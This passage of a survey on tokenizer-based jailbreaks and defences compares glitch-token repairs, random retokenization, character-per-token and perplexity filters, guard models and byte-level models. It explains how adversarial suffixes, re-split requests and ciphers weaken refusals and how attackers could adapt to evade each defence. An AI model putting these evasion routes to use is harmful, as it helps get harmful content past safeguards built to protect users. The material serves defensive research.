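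| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 713 | about 1% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0 | under 0.1% | 6.1% |

Each of these papers ranks its own method first, and the figures depend heavily on the test. Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner fixed 86.88% of glitch tokens on five older models, compared with 50.08% for GlitchProber. They counted only failures to repeat a token, and they apparently tested GlitchCleaner's adapter on the same tokens and prompts they had used to train it, so some of its success may be memorisation. They also found that their own simple implementation of GlitchProber made a Llama 2 model more than five times slower.

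Tang and colleagues' practical tests are more convincing. They asked five models to copy sentences, complete program code and answer questions about names that contain glitch tokens. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8% with GlitchPatch and to 57.9% with GlitchCleaner.

### Does repairing tokens stop attacks?

The last column of the table is some of the little evidence that a repair reduces attacks as well as errors. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports a much larger effect for GlitchEdit, which cut unsafe answers from an average of 96.36% to 2.87%. The starting rates are so different that the two tests can't have used equally strong attacks. The GlitchPatch test used randomly chosen glitch tokens, and the earlier GlitchEdit test may have used more effective ones.

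GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevented more unsafe answers. The paper doesn't report how often the models answered the same requests without a glitch token, so some of the remaining 6.1% may be unrelated to these tokens.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck found that re-splitting a harmful request into non-canonical tokens can weaken a model's refusal. GlitchPatch's replacements are also non-canonical, so it is reassuring that it reduced unsafe answers at all. But Geh and colleagues searched for splittings of the whole request that would weaken refusals, while GlitchPatch changes only the glitch token.

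These tests all insert glitch tokens that the repair was built to handle. An attacker who knows about the repair could run a search such as GCG over the other tokens. Llama-3.1-8B would still have about 109,500 of them, and Geiping and colleagues extracted hidden instructions from a model while choosing from only 1,582. *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, part of the documentation for the research tool vauban, recommends excluding glitch tokens from such searches because they make the model produce noise and waste a step. This is a weak source, but it also suggests that an optimised suffix doesn't need glitch tokens. A repair therefore probably stops people from exploiting known glitch tokens but does little against an optimised suffix.

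Developers could also prevent the problem by cleaning the vocabulary before they train the model. They could train the tokenizer on a sample of the model's own training text, then drop entries that rarely occur in it. No model has yet learned to rely on "Infrastructure" being one token, so dropping "rastructure" does much less harm. More varied training text may help too. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in the third. They attribute the drop to broader training data, although other things also changed between the versions. Nobody seems to have tested whether models with a cleaned vocabulary are harder to attack.

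### Splitting the input at random

If an adversarial suffix depends on its exact tokens, splitting the same text into different tokens should weaken it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this defence, called retokenization, along with other simple ones in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), soon after GCG appeared. The usual method is BPE-dropout, which skips some merges at random.

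In the toy vocabulary from the first section, the tokenizer needs four merges to turn l-o-w-e-s-t into low-est. In a simple version of the method that skips each merge with probability p,

chance that the canonical splitting survives = (1 − p)^(number of merges).

With p = 0.1, "lowest" keeps its usual tokens 66% of the time. A 20-token suffix that needs 80 merges would keep its usual tokens only about once in 4,600 attempts.

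However, the suffix may not need its original splitting to work. Many suffixes work on models that split them differently, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for ones that tolerate re-splitting. RAILS already does something similar by scoring each candidate under several models' tokenizers. The attacker could score each candidate on ten random splittings and keep those that work on most of them. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence is useful if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. The GCG attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations, so ten splittings per candidate would raise this to about 5 million, which is a substantial increase but still feasible for a determined attacker.

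Randomly splitting questions also makes models' answers to ordinary users less accurate. Zheng and colleagues found that performance generally declined further as the pieces became smaller, so stronger randomisation reduces accuracy more.

The effect on refusals is a bigger concern. Re-splitting a harmful request can weaken the model's refusal, but an attacker who can send only text normally can't exploit this. With random splitting, the service would split the attacker's request in a new non-canonical way at every attempt. A defence against suffixes could therefore make plain harmful requests more likely to succeed, unless the developer also trains the model to refuse under many splittings.

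### Training on many splittings

Steger and colleagues studied what happens when a model sees varied splittings during training. They used questions about the letters in words and compared three stages at which to introduce the variation:

- **In the original training.** A small model with 50 million parameters became more accurate, but only slightly more robust to unusual splittings.
- **In fine-tuning.** This had the largest effect. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on canonical tokens, scored 94.0% on canonical questions and 29.8 percentage points less on randomly split ones. After fine-tuning on varied splittings, it scored 96.2% and lost only 0.6 points.
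- **In the prompt.** An 8-billion-parameter Llama model saw ten solved examples before each question. With canonical examples, it scored 70.3% on randomly split questions. With re-split examples it scored about 81%.

The 29.8-point loss is unusually large because questions about letters depend heavily on how a word is split. On six general benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model lost between 2 and 7 points with canonical examples.

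Steger and colleagues also searched for the splittings most likely to cause a wrong answer. On these, the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on canonical tokens fell to 6.1%, compared with 69.6% for the model trained with Uniform-K, the best method of varied training. Uniform-K chooses with equal probability among all splittings with a given number of extra tokens. StochasTok, an existing method, did less well, partly because it repeatedly splits one token into two and can't reach every splitting. For instance, it can't produce re-vol-ution, because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary.

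Training on varied splittings doesn't make the finished model slower, since users' text can still be split into canonical tokens. But the study covers only question answering, not refusals or longer answers. An obvious next step is to include varied splittings in safety training and repeat the search for harmful requests.

A hosted service that accepts token IDs can prevent re-splitting attacks more simply by converting the IDs to text and tokenizing the text again, which restores the canonical splitting.

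### Counting characters per token

Some defences leave the tokens as they are and reject suspicious input. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a very cheap filter against requests hidden in a cipher or another encoding. BPE creates long tokens for strings that are common in ordinary text, so encoded text splits into shorter ones. The filter computes

characters per token = (characters in the prompt) / (tokens in the prompt)

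and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 for the four tokenizers they tested, from Qwen 3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

The example is a passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. The first two rows below give the token counts of the plain and enciphered passages for GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has a threshold of 2.92. The third row is an estimate for the plain passage with 60 enciphered characters added.

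| Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain passage | 613 | 128 | 4.79 |
| Enciphered passage | 613 | 294 | 2.09 |
| Plain passage plus 60 enciphered characters | 673 | 157 | 4.29 |

The filter catches the enciphered passage but misses the mixed one. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest checking short windows of about five tokens, which would find the enciphered part. They give an example but no error rate. Short windows give a filter many more chances to raise a false alarm. A 128-token prompt contains 124 windows of five tokens, and if each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, up to 12% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger the filter.

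For whole prompts, the reported accuracy is above 99% for all five encodings and all four tokenizers. For a given tokenizer, four of the encodings have exactly the same accuracy, probably because the filter caught nearly all the encoded prompts and its errors were harmless prompts that it flagged. If so, it wrongly flagged between about 0.4% and 1.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the tokenizer. Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so the error rate on new prompts could be higher.

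All the original prompts were in English, and other kinds of text would cause more false alarms. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so at Qwen3.8-27B's average of 3.84 bytes per token, Chinese text has only about 1.3 characters per token, far below the threshold. Less common languages that split into many short tokens could have the same problem, as could lists of numbers, at least with Qwen's single-digit tokens. Web addresses and program code with many symbols and short variable names are also likely to cause false alarms.

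For Chinese and Arabic, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer. It often splits a Chinese character into incomplete pieces, and each piece turns into at least one replacement character when the program decodes it separately. The decoded pieces are therefore longer in total than the original text, and the filter uses this difference to identify text that isn't in the Latin alphabet. The researchers didn't test encoded text in these languages. If the filter let all non-Latin text through, an attacker could get past it by using a cipher in Chinese or Arabic.

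### What filters miss

The characters-per-token filter is designed to detect encoded text, and Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test it on adversarial suffixes. A suffix made of whole words in a meaningless order can have a normal number of characters per token. A perplexity filter, which flags unlikely sequences, is better suited to detecting this kind of suffix.

In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes passed a perplexity filter. When they changed the search to favour likely text, the attack's success rate soon fell to about that of requests without a suffix. With suffixes of ten tokens instead of 20, however, the attack succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% of the prompts passed a filter that checked ten tokens at a time. The filters also flagged between 6% and 9% of harmless instructions on average, which is too many for most services.

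Later searches were much better at evading filters. Random search kept most of its success under Boreiko and colleagues' limit on rare token pairs, though this limit was looser than the 2023 filters. A stricter filter cut RAILS's success on Llama-2-7B by more than half. Strict filters can therefore make attacks harder, but developers have to reject or specially handle many harmless prompts. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found a similar trade-off for models that grade translations. Perplexity filters suppressed attacks but made the models considerably less useful, and asking a language model to detect attacks gave the best balance.

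Readable attacks avoid these filters. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines requests framed as fiction, hypothetical questions or role-play. These prompts have normal perplexity, and removing any short part doesn't make them harmless, because the harmful content is in the meaning of the whole text.

### A different tokenizer for each model or guard

Giving every model its own tokenizer would probably do little to stop attacks from transferring when the suffixes are sent as text, because nearly identical tokens gave almost no advantage in the attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and RAILS can search on several tokenizers at once.

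A separate vocabulary would help more against attacks that depend on particular IDs or merge rules. An altered tokenizer file made for one model wouldn't fit another, and a pair of incomplete characters would usually split differently. Glitch tokens may be a partial exception. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that they cause unsafe answers across model families and tokenizers, and in commercial and moderation systems. A string that is a single glitch token in one vocabulary is often several ordinary tokens in another, so part of its effect may come from the string itself.

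To change an existing model's tokenizer, the developer would have to retrain the model or transplant a vocabulary, and a transplant can harm abilities such as arithmetic and can carry a hidden token. Adding a few tokens takes much less work. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes five extra tokens with specially trained embeddings, which a developer can add to the input when security matters and leave out otherwise. Of the defences compared, they came closest to stopping every hand-written injection without making the model less useful. They were also the best defence against optimised attacks among those that don't retrain the model. An attacker with access to the model could include these tokens when searching for an attack.

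A guard is a separate program that screens requests for the main model. Giving it a different tokenizer from the main model's is both an advantage and a risk. The TokenBreak attack (Schulz, Yeung and Evans) changes a text so that a classifier misreads it while the main model still understands it. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) still lists TokenBreak among the main ways to exploit tokenizers. If the guard and the main model split text differently, there may be more texts that only the guard misreads. With the same tokenizer, they may share some weaknesses, but a text that confuses the guard is also more likely to confuse the model.

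Two guards with different tokenizers would be a better use of diversity, provided the service blocks any request that either one flags. If each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss 1%, but they would also raise nearly twice as many false alarms as a single guard. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because guards are often trained on similar examples. An attacker who could see both guards' scores could also use them to search for an attack that gets past both.

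### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model removes several weaknesses, because no one can re-split its input and its vocabulary has no long entries from merging. It still needs markers for roles.

A byte vocabulary doesn't reduce the number of suffixes an attacker can search. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 Llama 2 tokens. At four bytes per token, a suffix of similar length is 80 bytes long, and there are 256⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁹³, of those. Many aren't valid text, but the attacker can still use every valid text that a token-based search could find. The attacker could also add a byte-level model to the sources in RAILS.

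Recent tests of these models measure accuracy on noisy text rather than resistance to attacks. Three of the tests use HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible of four endings, and alter the text by deleting or repeating characters, adding spaces or changing capitals. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that the accuracy of token-based Llama 3.2 models fell sharply after even minor changes, and that byte-level models did much better. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), the new byte-level model averaged 29.00% across normal and altered text, only slightly above the 27.73% of a standard Transformer. Guessing would give 25%.

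*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested models with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. Altering a problem included changing its spacing or indentation.

| Model | Solved, original problems | Solved, altered problems |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 32.9% | 14.9% |
| Byte-level | 26.2% | 18.7% |
| Trained mostly on tokens, runs on bytes | 32.9% | 19.1% |

The ordinary byte-level model did better on altered problems but worse on the originals. The third model avoided this trade-off by training mostly on tokenized text, which is shorter and so takes less compute to train on, while also learning to read bytes.

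Developers can also convert an existing model to read bytes. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) does this in two stages, and the models were less robust after the second stage than after the first. Reading bytes therefore doesn't guarantee robustness. These models still split text into groups of bytes, but they use a learned component instead of fixed merge rules. An attacker might be able to manipulate that component too.

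Another method keeps a token-based model and calculates the exact probability of each next byte from the model's token probabilities. Altıntaş and colleagues tried it on their model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Forty examples took several hours, compared with a few minutes for the normal evaluation.

A model that handles random misspellings well may still be vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. It handles misspellings by recovering the original meaning, but a suffix has no original meaning to recover, and the attacker chooses it for its effect on the model. To test whether byte-level input helps against suffixes, researchers could give a token-based model and a byte-level version of it the same safety training, then run the same suffix search on both.
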